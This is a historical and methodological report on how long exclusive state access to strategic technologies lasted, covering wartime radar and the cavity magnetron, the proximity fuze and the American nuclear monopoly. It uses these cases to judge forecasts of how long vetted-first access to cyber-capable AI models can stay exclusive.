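# How long exclusive government or military use of past strategic technologies lasted, and what this suggests for vetted-first access to AI

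## What counts as exclusive access, and when does it end?

Exclusive access to a technology means that one holder, or a small chosen group, can do something with it that nobody else can do yet. Radar, nuclear weapons, detailed satellite images, strong cryptography, precise satellite navigation and undisclosed software flaws each gave some state, for a while, an ability that its rivals or its own citizens lacked.

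In 2026 AI developers began giving their most capable models for cyber work to screened defenders before, or instead of, the general public. This report calls this vetted-first access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs one such programme, Project Glasswing. It is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws in important software before attackers get an equally strong model, so it is more useful the longer others lack one. Anthropic's announcement of April 7, *Project Glasswing* (2026), warned that defending the world's software might take years. Eight weeks later, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company expected many other AI firms to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. If both estimates hold, the head start will end well before the repairs are complete.

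Earlier head starts offer one way to check a forecast like that, but only if their durations measure the same thing in each case, and often they don't.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The exclusive period runs from a holder's first working use of a capability to a stated end event. The end event can be defined as a rival's first success, a leak, public sale, or a workaround, meaning a way to get the restricted performance without the holder's permission.

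In a hypothetical case, a government physicist writes down the principle for a camera that sees through fog. That happens in 1950, a prototype works in 1954, and the air force first flies missions with the camera in 1956. A rival state tests its own in 1960. The advantage lasted ten years counted from the idea, six from the working prototype, and four from the first use. None of these counts is wrong, but a comparison that starts from the idea for one technology and from the first use for another will produce differences unrelated to how quickly rivals caught up.

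The same problem arises in real data. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how fast secrets leak from three exposed scandals, including the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. Its forensic laboratory opened in 1932, and a whistleblower exposed the methods 66 years later, in 1998. Grimes instead counted from 1992, when the whistleblower's letters had made his superiors aware of the problem, which gives 6 years. His estimate of the yearly chance that any one participant reveals the secret changes roughly tenfold depending on which start date is used.

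The length of Anthropic's forecast also depends on the start date. Its 6 to 12 months from June would be about 8 to 14 months from the April announcement. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner would start counting even earlier. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time available for building defences an "adaptation buffer", which starts when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability. That may be before any model has it, so better forecasting lengthens the buffer even if rivals catch up just as quickly. This is a sensible way to measure preparation time, but it doesn't measure the exclusive period.

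The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* uses "lead time" for the period in which an adversary lacks secret information about a weapon. Four things can end it: the adversary discovers the same thing independently, someone discloses it by accident, someone discloses it on purpose, or the owner declassifies it. The list was made for information, and the advantage a capability gives can end in other ways. Suppose that in 1967 civilian surveyors learn to combine ordinary photographs into a picture nearly as good as the fog camera's, and that in 1972 a company starts selling the camera itself. For many purposes, the government's advantage would have ended in 1967, even though nobody had leaked anything.

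### Rivals, the public and the moving frontier

The time to second holder is how long it takes another state or developer to get the capability, which is four years for the fog camera. The time to public availability is how long it takes people outside governments and vetted groups to get it, which is sixteen years, or eleven if the surveyors' workaround counts. A defence ministry worried about an enemy air force cares about the first measure, while an airline cares about the second. Anthropic's figure of 6 to 12 months is for many other developers having such models, so a second holder could appear sooner. The company adds that these developers could release their models without safeguards against misuse, a further step that may take more time.

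For AI, public availability depends on how a developer releases a model. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it acquires in training, and whoever has them can run it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through its own service or a partner's, so it can screen users, block some requests and withdraw access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The open-weight lag is the number of months between when a closed model reaches some measured level and when an open-weight model does. Toner says that private frontier models usually come first and openly available equivalents follow months or years later, and she thinks the delay is worth having.

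Toner gives an economic explanation for why the equivalents arrive. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls fast. She estimates that it often takes only a couple of years before a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a high-end gaming chip. A policy can therefore restrict access to the frontier, which moves as models improve, or to a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice break into a power grid. Toner argues that restricting access can work for the frontier but gets steadily harder for a fixed capability.

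How long an advantage lasts depends on which of two kinds it is. Fixed-level exclusivity means being the only one able to do a given thing, and it ends when others can do it too. A standing lead means staying ahead of others as everyone improves. Suppose one developer reaches every level of skill eight months before its nearest rival. Its standing lead lasts as long as this pattern holds, but it has each new skill to itself for only eight months. The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel advising the Pentagon, made much the same point about weapons research, warning that a lead is transitory "unless each advance is followed by another".

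Which of the two matters depends on the harm. A hospital running old software is in danger from any attacker above a certain level of skill, however far ahead the best laboratory has moved. Toner grants that defenders with the newest model can, to some extent and in some cases, beat attackers with last year's. But she treats this as one part of preparation, since much of what defence requires, such as retraining a water company's staff, does not come with the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. For vetted-first access to cyber models, then, it is usually more useful to measure how long others take to reach a fixed level of capability.

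### Keeping a capability and keeping a secret

A holder can keep a capability to itself while the whole world knows that it exists. The Defense Science Board's task force thought that the existence of the most important discoveries had never stayed secret, and gave the example of the discovery that an atomic bomb can be made to work. It considered information close to production worth protecting, namely detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. A rival who knows that something is possible can spend money on it without fearing a dead end, but still has most of the work to do.

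A secret can also outlive the exclusivity it was meant to protect, because a rival who makes the same discovery has good reason to keep it secret too. The first holder still believes it is alone, and a historian who dates the end of the advantage from its public disclosure makes the same mistake. Durations based on leaks and declassifications are therefore upper limits on how long the holder was actually alone. This is less of a problem on the holder's side for Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of Glasswing, because Anthropic announced the model and described its capabilities on the day the programme began, and restricted only its use.

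### From past cases to a yearly chance

People with long experience of military secrets have disagreed about how long they last. The military journalist Hanson Baldwin held that no military secret lasts long. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, said in 1948 that the facts were against this view. He cited the years of work on detecting submarines with pulses, which had stayed secret to his country's great benefit. In 1970 the Defense Science Board's task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital.

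Bush relied on one good case and Baldwin on a general impression. A base rate is meant to be more systematic. It measures how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The choice of reference class determines much of the answer. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, chiefly because influential people were already proposing to copy the rules made for them. That is a reasonable way to choose cases for a study of rules, but it would be a poor way to sample durations, because well-known technologies may not be typical. Vermeer also points out that each of these "technologies" is a group of devices, systems and know-how, so "encryption" might count as one case or as twenty.

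*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It defends the comparison against the complaint that the two fields are too different, because the comparison supplies concepts, warnings and a sense of what governments might be willing to consider. I would not take that defence as a reason to estimate how long exclusive access to AI will last from how long it lasted for nuclear technology.

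The length of an advantage in one technology is a good guide to its length in another only to the extent that the two advantages end for similar reasons.

In some cases the exclusive period is still running, so we know only its minimum length. Leaving out these unfinished cases makes exclusive periods look shorter than they are. For example, if three capabilities stayed exclusive for 2, 3 and 4 years and a fourth is still exclusive after 20, the three finished cases give three losses in nine years of exclusive access, or 33% a year. Including the fourth gives three losses in 29 years, or about 10% a year.

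A yearly chance of this kind is the simplest summary of a set of durations. Call it h. To have the capability still to itself after t years, a holder must get through every one of those years without losing it, and if the chance is the same each year, the probability of that is

$(1-h)^t$

With h = 20% and t = 3, the chance that the advantage lasts three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 10% a year the chance is 73%, and at 40% it is 22%. A rate of 20% corresponds to an average life of roughly five years, which is the Defense Science Board's guess. At that rate, half of all advantages end within a little over three years, but a few long-lived ones raise the average.

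The formula assumes that age makes no difference. An advantage that has already lasted ten years has the same 51% chance of lasting three more as one that has just begun. Grimes, who applied a continuous version of the formula to conspiracies, made this assumption explicit in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, where he calls the process "memoryless". The assumption is doubtful for technology. Rivals working on the same problem get closer every year, which raises the chance of loss. More people also learn the secret, and in the Federation of American Scientists' account the risk of disclosure grows at least in proportion to their number. When the rate changes, each year needs its own figure. If the chance of loss is 10%, 20% and 40% in successive years, the holder's chance of lasting all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%. Grimes's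 *Correction* (2016) to his first paper addressed this problem, since his original equation held only for a constant rate. A constant rate is still useful for comparing cases, but it should not be treated as a law.

### The secrets nobody counts

A worse problem is that the known cases are a biased sample. We can't see the secrets that governments are still keeping, so the longest advantages are missing from the record, which makes exclusive periods look too short. Advantages that lasted a few weeks are also missing, because hardly anyone writes their history, and this makes exclusive periods look too long.

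Grimes concedes that he had only exposed conspiracies to work with, and that this may have made his leak rate too high. He doubts that the effect is large, arguing that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. But Watergate is also an exposed conspiracy, so it cannot show how many others stayed hidden.

American patent law offers a rare view of restrictions that usually stay hidden. When an agency judges that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order. While the order is in force, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent (Federal Register, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, with 356 imposed during the year and 40 rescinded. Agencies renew most orders every year, according to the Federation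 of American Scientists (2017). The 40 rescissions were about 0.65% of the 6,155 orders in force when the year began. If that rate stayed constant, about half the orders would still be in force after a century.

Rescinding a secrecy order is only one way exclusive access can end. An order can remain in force long after an engineer abroad has had the same idea, so the low rate of rescission does not show that secret inventions stay exclusive for a hundred years. Still, a study of only the 40 inventions released that year would cover well under 1% of the total and would include only inventions whose secrecy had ended. Adding more released inventions would not remove that bias. There is also no comparable register of advantages that vanished within weeks, so we cannot tell whether leaving those out roughly offsets leaving out the inventions that are still secret.

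## How long did Allied radar advantages last in the Second World War?

Radar detects distant objects by sending out pulses of radio waves and picking up the echoes, and the delay before each echo shows how far away the object is. Eight countries developed radar independently between 1934 and 1939. French engineers tested an early set on the liner *Normandie* in 1935 to detect obstacles (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, *The Cavity Magnetron*, 2013). Britain and Germany both had working radar systems when they went to war in September 1939.

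No country ever had radar to itself, but for a time only the Allies had a series of improvements to it. The most important was the cavity magnetron, a compact and powerful source of very short radio waves.

### The cavity magnetron

The wavelength of a radar limits how narrow a beam it can form. An antenna of width D sends waves of length λ into a beam whose angle, in radians, is roughly

$\theta \approx \lambda / D$

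A radar with a wavelength of 1.5 metres, which early British airborne sets used, would need an antenna 15 metres wide to produce a beam of about 6 degrees. At 10 centimetres, it would need an antenna only one metre wide, which an aircraft can carry. The broad beams of the older sets also struck the ground, and the reflections hid any target farther away than the aircraft's own height. British researchers therefore wanted at least a kilowatt of power at about 10 centimetres, but the sources they had produced only a few watts.

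In a magnetron, a magnetic field makes electrons circle a hot cathode inside a vacuum tube. The cavity version surrounds the cathode with a copper block that has hollows cut into it. Electrons passing the openings set up oscillations in the hollows, somewhat as air blown across the neck of a bottle produces a note, and the size of the hollows determines the wavelength. John Randall and Henry Boot, physicists at Birmingham University, first ran their cavity magnetron on 21 February 1940. It produced 400 watts at a wavelength of just under 10 centimetres.

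The Birmingham researchers didn't know that others had already built cavity magnetrons. Blanchard and colleagues describe a four-cavity magnetron that N. F. Alekseev and D. D. Malairov built in Leningrad in 1936–37. It produced 300 watts at 9 centimetres, but its cathode burned out at higher power. In Japan, Shigeru Nakajima had an eight-cavity device producing 500 watts at 10 centimetres in April 1939, ten months before the Birmingham test, and the Japanese navy kept the work secret. Britain therefore had no exclusive period if it is counted from the first laboratory device.

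Britain's real lead was in making the magnetron usable. The Birmingham prototype had wax seals and ran attached to a vacuum pump. Eric Megaw's team at Britain's General Electric Company (GEC) turned it into a sealed, air-cooled tube with a light permanent magnet. On 6 May 1940, days before the German breakthrough, the physicist Maurice Ponte brought Megaw a French magnetron with an oxide-coated cathode, which lasted longer at high power. Megaw used a cathode of that type in his next model. According to the University of Edinburgh (2024), this raised the output from 3 to 15 kilowatts, and by 1941 it was over 100. An experimental radar using a magnetron detected an aircraft in mid-August 1940 and a surfaced submarine 11 km away in September. Flight trials followed in March 1941.

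By then Britain had already shared the secret. Its government feared that Germany, which could use the industry of occupied Europe, would outproduce Britain, and it wanted American factories to make the new equipment. In September 1940 a delegation led by the scientist Henry Tizard took a GEC magnetron to North America. The official American historian James Baxter called it the "most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores" (quoted in Redhead, 2001, *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and its Introduction into Canada*). The time to second holder, if a friendly one counts, was therefore under seven months. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up its Radiation Laboratory that autumn to develop radars around the device. Brittain (1985) counts more than 100 systems that used the magnetrons developed there. From then on an alliance held the advantage, and the relevant rival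 was Germany.

### H2S, a secret that had to fly over Germany

H2S was a radar that scanned the ground below a bomber and drew a rough map of it on a screen, so the crew could find a town at night or through cloud. British crews badly needed this help. In *Historical Notes on H2S* (1945), Bernard Lovell, a physicist who had worked on the radar, cites an official estimate that before the spring of 1942 only 10% of British night sorties reached the target area.

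Bombers using H2S would carry magnetrons over enemy country, where some would certainly crash. A magnetron is mostly a solid block of copper, so it tends to survive a crash. Ministers at first forbade its use in H2S and told the engineers to use a klystron, a more fragile tube whose principles they believed the Germans already knew. Within a few months the engineers got 5 to 10 kilowatts out of klystrons, but this was not enough. On 15 July 1942 the Secretary of State for Air allowed them to return to the magnetron, but did not decide whether it could be flown over Germany. The engineers also tried to build a charge that would destroy the magnetron in a crash. In their most successful trial, the charge blew a ten-foot hole in the side of a Junkers 88, but an expert could still work out the magnetron's dimensions from the fragments.

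American scientists objected as well. In *The Americans' reaction to the magnetron*, an interview recorded in 2007, Lovell remembered a delegation in autumn 1942 that thought the magnetron could win the war and feared that Germany would turn a captured one against the Allies. The Americans had also tried to reproduce H2S and failed. The British government decided to allow H2S over enemy territory only if the Soviet army held the line of the Volga, and it gave permission when the Germans were defeated at Stalingrad.

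On the night of 30–31 January 1943, thirteen aircraft carrying H2S radar set out to mark Hamburg for the main bomber force. Six reached the city with the radar still working. The bombing was scattered, and most of the bombs apparently fell in the river Elbe and the surrounding land, according to an RAF campaign report reprinted in Back to Normandy's *The 428 Sqdn left from Dishforth at 1943-01-31 at 2:12*.

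Three nights later a Stirling bomber carrying H2S crashed near Rotterdam, and the Germans recovered the set.

### What Germany did with the set

Shortly before the capture, on 15 January 1943, the German air ministry had refused to reopen the centimetre-wave laboratories it had closed, and called the decision irrevocable. The wreck led it to reverse that policy within weeks. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) uses the minutes of the committee that took charge to reconstruct what followed. The committee first met on 22 February and ordered six copies of the British set. By 19 May the electronics firm Telefunken had delivered four copies of the magnetron, and by 22 June German engineers had flown a radar assembled mainly from British parts.

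Moving from a working copy to equipment in service took much longer. The German redesign, called Berlin A, took up half the space of H2S and weighed 60% less. At least nine test sets existed by February 1944 and about 35 by the middle of that year, although the Luftwaffe made little use of them. German night fighters got a centimetre radar only in the last days of the war. The length of the Allied lead in airborne centimetre radar therefore depends on which of these events ends it:

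| End event | Date | Time since British flight trials began in March 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Germans recover an H2S set | February 1943 | 1 year 11 months |
| Germans fly a set rebuilt mainly from British parts | June 1943 | 2 years 3 months |
| About 35 sets of German design delivered | mid-1944 | over 3 years |
| Night fighters use a German set in combat | spring 1945 | about 4 years |

Blanchard and colleagues put the Allied lead over German radar at two or three years, which fits the middle of this range. Counting from the first raid on Hamburg instead gives less than five months before a German copy was flying. That shorter figure measures how fast Germany could copy a set it already had, and leaves out the earlier years when it had none.

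Even the longer figures partly reflect the bombing of Germany. In July 1943 the firm Sanitas was making ten magnetrons a week. Bombs then destroyed its works, and Telefunken could supply only five a month against a target of a hundred. The Germans also lacked good magnets, test equipment and detector crystals. Bauer argues from this that German engineers understood the technology well but were held back by wartime conditions. He is probably right about the months after the capture, when production lagged behind the quick laboratory work. A rival at peace might have had radar sets in service a year earlier, so the last two rows of the table are poor guides to how long such a lead would last in peacetime.

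Bauer's argument doesn't explain why Germany had nothing to build on in 1943. In *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*, Lovell describes a 1943 report that reached him decades later, in which Otto Hachenberg, a Telefunken engineer who had examined the wreck, said the British magnetron was copied from a Russian patent. It wasn't, since Randall and Boot had worked without knowledge of the Soviet device, but Hachenberg clearly knew the idea. Lovell had asked him in the 1970s why Germany hadn't used it, and Hachenberg answered that Hitler had ordered engineers to carry on with the equipment they already had. This account rests on Hachenberg's memory, as reported by Lovell more than thirty years later, though the air ministry's closure of its laboratories lends it some support.

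The British had therefore been protecting mostly the knowledge that the magnetron was worth building, along with the details of how to build it well, and the Germans learned both from the crash.

### The cost of waiting

Lovell came to think the secrecy had been a mistake. In *My paper on the story of the magnetron* he estimated that it delayed the equipment by six months. He thought the delay made little difference to the bombers, which had other navigation aids, but a great deal to Coastal Command, which hunted submarines with a modified H2S. He calculated that almost a million tons of merchant shipping would have survived without the delay.

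Lovell said that this was "just calculation", and the estimate is probably too high. Work on the klystron took up roughly the first half of 1942, but in his 1945 account Lovell also blamed the delay on poor results at high altitude, a disruptive move to a new site and the crash of a test aircraft that killed five of his team. These problems would have held up H2S whichever tube it used. An earlier start might also have led the Germans to respond sooner.

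A radar advantage can also end when the enemy learns to detect the radar, as happened in the submarine war. A detector is much simpler than a radar because it only has to receive the pulses. The Germans designed one called Naxos soon after the crash and were already building it by hand in early 1943. Until it entered service in September 1943, submarines had no warning of the centimetre radar that Coastal Command had been using since the spring, because their existing receivers couldn't pick up such short waves. The surprise lasted about six months, roughly a year less than Germany took after the capture to deliver a few dozen radars of its own. Over Germany, H2S transmissions also made the bombers easier to detect. From a test tower, a version of Naxos could find the direction of bombers up to 200 km away. In July 1944 a British signals officer recommended that crews leave H2S off until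 they were within 40 miles of enemy territory.

The British stayed ahead by moving to a shorter wavelength. Their first bombers with 3-centimetre H2S arrived in November 1943, when Germany had only a few trial copies of the 9-centimetre set. An aircraft carrying a 3-centimetre set soon crashed too, and Telefunken had almost rebuilt the set by March 1944. Bauer counts about three German prototypes of such a radar at the end of the war. The Germans learned of each wavelength soon after the Allies began using it over land, but Allied crews kept flying with better equipment.

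### Window and the proximity fuze

Both sides found that cheap metal strips could blind radar, but each delayed using them for fear of showing the other how to do the same. Strips cut to about half a radar's wavelength reflect its pulses strongly, and a cloud of them dropped from an aircraft fills the screen with false echoes. The British called the strips Window and the Germans called them *Düppel*. Both had tested them by 1942. The RAF held back for over a year and first used Window on the night of 24–25 July 1943, in a raid on Hamburg. The Luftwaffe dropped its own strips over England that October.

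Both sides had thought of Window, so holding it back preserved only the surprise of the first attack. Britain's exclusive use then lasted about eleven weeks, but the damage to German defences lasted much longer. Bauer reports that by April 1944 German trials had found only one real remedy, moving to centimetre-wave radar, against which an attacker would need perhaps 25 times as many strips. German industry could not yet supply those radars in quantity, so the Allied lead in magnetrons prolonged Window's usefulness even though Germany already knew the technique.

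The proximity fuze stayed secret for longer. It is a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell that sends out waves and sets off the shell when their reflection shows that a target is close, so gunners don't have to hit an aircraft directly or guess the time of flight. The US Navy first shot down an aircraft with it in January 1943. For almost two years, Allied commanders kept the fuze out of land battles in Europe because the Germans could recover and study shells that failed to explode there, whereas those fired at sea sank. They released it for use against ground troops in December 1944, during the German offensive in the Ardennes.

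Germany had no comparable fuze in service when it surrendered, so the exclusive period against Germany lasted at least 28 months and might have been longer had the war continued. Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer spying for the Soviet Union, gave it a complete fuze in December 1944, 23 months after the first combat use. The ban on using the fuze over land reduced the risk of capture but did not prevent theft by someone with access to the factory.

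### Radar becomes public

Public availability took longer than most of these periods, largely because governments chose to wait. After the war, the Radiation Laboratory's staff wrote up what they had learned in 28 books, which began to appear in 1947, about seven years after the Birmingham test and six after the first flight trials. Radar spread to merchant ships and civil aviation, and the first microwave ovens, which use a magnetron to heat food, also date from 1947. If the war had ended in 1943, the books would probably have appeared sooner, so the delay reflects how long the Allies wanted secrecy more than how long they could have kept it.

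In April 1953 Nakajima visited the Science Museum in London, where the early British magnetron was on open display. He said that at first he couldn't tell it apart from the one his own group had built.

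## How long did the American nuclear monopoly last?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and 44 days. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. His *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) reported that the first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

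The event that ended the monopoly is clearer than any of those for radar, but the Soviet government did not announce it. American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the explosion in early September, and President Truman told the public on 23 September. Soviet leaders had wanted to build up a stock of bombs before anyone found out. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Truman's announcement astonished them. Without the air sampling, American planners might have kept relying on a monopoly that no longer existed.

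### Later holders and the hydrogen bomb

Nine other states have built nuclear weapons since the United States did. Israel built its first bomb in secret, in 1967 according to Carl Robichaud in the magazine *Asterisk*. South Africa also built its weapons in secret, and dismantled all six in 1989. The other dates in the table are those of first tests.

| State | First test or first weapon | Time since the first American test |
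|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| France | February 1960 | 14 years 7 months |
| China | October 1964 | 19 years 3 months |
| Israel | 1967 | about 22 years |
| India | May 1974 | 28 years 10 months |
| South Africa | around 1980 | about 35 years |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 52 years 10 months |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61 years 3 months |

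How soon a country got the bomb evidently depended on more than knowing how to make one. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project and took home a great deal of what they had learned, though Congress ended most sharing with Britain in 1946. Yet Britain first tested a bomb three years after the Soviet Union did. It had decided to build one only in 1947, and it spent far less on the work than the Soviet Union.

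The hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, with a fission bomb to start the reaction. The United States exploded the first large two-stage device on 1 November 1952. About nine months later, on 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb with layers of fusion fuel around a fission core. It was much less powerful, and its design could not be scaled up in the same way. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, three years and three weeks after the American test. The three-year figure is the right one for the ability to build bombs of almost unlimited power. The nine-month figure is fairer for comparing when each side had a usable weapon with some fusion in it, because the American device of 1952 was far too heavy to use as a weapon, whereas an aircraft could carry the Soviet bomb of 1953.

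### What the Soviet Union needed

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a fast chain reaction. Uranium-235 is fissile, but it makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium is also fissile, and it forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium. To make the plutonium, engineers had to mine uranium, refine it into very pure metal, irradiate the metal in a large reactor and extract the plutonium chemically. They then had to set off the bomb by implosion, which means squeezing a ball of plutonium with a carefully shaped shell of ordinary explosive.

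The Soviet Union already had the physicists. Researchers at RAND, an American defence think tank, read Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 and concluded that nuclear physics was as advanced there as anywhere, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940, about six months after Roosevelt set up his.

The German invasion interrupted this work, and espionage helped restart it. Soviet intelligence obtained a secret British study, the Maud Report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible. Stalin decided to resume research in 1942, while German armies were still advancing, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. But the project stayed small. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, thought progress was too slow, but even in the summer of 1945 Stalin and his colleagues felt no urgency, according to a 1995 Carnegie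 Corporation of New York account of the historian David Holloway's research. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, distrusted the intelligence he was receiving.

After Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work, Soviet leaders made building one the country's first priority, and it took them four years. The Americans had taken about three and a half, and Gordin notes that no country has ever done it faster. Much of the American lead therefore came from starting serious work earlier.

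The United States then published the Smyth report, an official history that outlined how it had made the bomb and also served as a physics textbook. It went on public sale in 1945, and one American official paid 35 cents for his copy, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). The report left out the details of bomb design but described the production methods that had worked, so Soviet planners could avoid spending years on ones that hadn't. Beria told his scientists to follow the American process as closely as they could.

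*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, described the monopoly as consisting of bombs, factories, skilled workers, practical experience and raw materials, as well as theoretical knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build up most of this for itself, because the bombing of Hiroshima and the Smyth report gave it information but not uranium or a reactor.

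### How much time did the spies save?

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of the implosion bomb. The young physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass also described it, in differing detail. Wartime security at Los Alamos caught none of them (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015). Two historians identified a fourth spy there, the engineer Oscar Seborer, some 70 years after he passed on information about the design, according to *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019).

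The intelligence material was good enough for Soviet engineers to copy the American plutonium bomb. One document contained so much design detail that Yuli Khariton, the chief Soviet bomb designer, opposed its publication about half a century later, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet Union are between one and two years. The newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* records a November 1950 interview in which Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs alone. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the spies together. If these estimates are right, the monopoly would have lasted five or six years without espionage.

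Historians disagree about how reliable such figures are. Wellerstein thinks the time saved by espionage is very hard to quantify. Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the intelligence and repeated the work themselves. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues that it existed, so he suggested promising lines of research in seminars and let them do the experiments. Alexei Kojevnikov, a historian of Soviet science, has argued that the intelligence mainly let Khariton skip some slow and dangerous experiments to find out how much plutonium a bomb needs.

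The time savings from espionage also can't simply be added up, because the Soviet Union designed the bomb and made the plutonium at the same time, and a test needed both. If the design would have taken three years without spies and the plutonium four, stolen drawings that cut the design to one year would not have brought the test any closer. Wellerstein stresses that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon lies in producing the fissile material, and that the Soviet Union had to work out most of this for itself. Its first production reactor started only in June 1948, fourteen months before the test. The first Soviet bomb was a copy, but this doesn't show that copying saved two years. A saving of a year or more is still possible, because the spies also passed on some information about production, which may well have mattered more than the bomb design.

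### Who forecast the Soviet bomb correctly?

Most American officials and scientists expected the nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. They were well placed to predict its length, because they had already built the bomb and were watching only one rival try to build it.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant | autumn 1944 | 3 or 4 years | 1947–48 |
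| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years after the first demonstration | 1948–49 |
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| American intelligence | July 1949 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

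The best forecast came from *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. It gave two reasons for expecting a short monopoly. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American work even if the United States kept all its results secret. The United States also could not corner the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was very likely to have large deposits.

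The forecast by Bush and his wartime colleague Conant is harder to judge. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* says they thought the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years. That is slightly too early if counted from when they wrote, but almost exactly right if counted from the first American test. Gordin finds this ambiguity throughout the forecasts, since few people said what date they were counting from or whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a bomb that could reach America. "Five years" remained a popular estimate from 1945 to 1949 because people came to count it from whenever they gave it.

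Groves had more secret information than any other forecaster, but his forecast was less accurate than most. He knew that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that a devastated economy could build a nuclear industry. Gordin thinks Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down but wrong to assume that they would work under normal conditions. Stalin could take labour, materials and factories from everything else, however much his people suffered. Gordin concludes that the physicists' forecasts were closer mainly because physics was the one part of the work that terror could not speed up. That seems a little unfair to Franck and colleagues, who had also judged the uranium supply correctly.

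The intelligence analysts underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. The Soviet ores they knew about were poor and scarce, and the United States had restricted exports of equipment for processing them. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his works had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the works was shipping 30 tons of calcium a month to the Soviet Union, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the analysts set this evidence aside because it didn't fit their estimate of Soviet ore, which they had based on prewar geological surveys. Soviet miners had been working deposits in the Urals since 1946.

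The analysts were nearly right about how long the Soviet Union would need to get from a first reactor to a bomb. In June 1947 they assumed that it had just reached the stage of a small pilot reactor, which the United States had reached in December 1942. The Americans had then taken two years and seven months to build a bomb, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviet programme took almost the same time, although Steury argues that American experience did not provide a valid timetable for it. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, and the bomb test came two years and eight months later. The analysts' large error was their "most probable" date of mid-1953, which allowed years for shortages that turned out to be less severe.

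The analysts had further warning in 1949. Their July estimate mentioned signs that the Soviet Union had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, but suggested that it might have built the plant before it had any plutonium to extract. After the test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* compared the explosion with the July estimate, which had given mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. Steury says the mid-1953 date last appeared on 24 August, five days before the test. However, Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, found a paper that repeated it after the test, three days before Truman's announcement.

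The Franck Report also estimated that other countries would need 8 or 10 years to draw even with the United States if it kept working hard on nuclear weapons. That was about right for the type of weapon, since the Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb ten years after Hiroshima, but far too short for the number of weapons, since the Soviet stockpile overtook the American one only in the late 1970s.

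### Why the public still has no access

More than 81 years after the first nuclear test, no private person or company is known to have had a nuclear weapon. The period without public availability is therefore still running, and it is by far the longest in this comparison.

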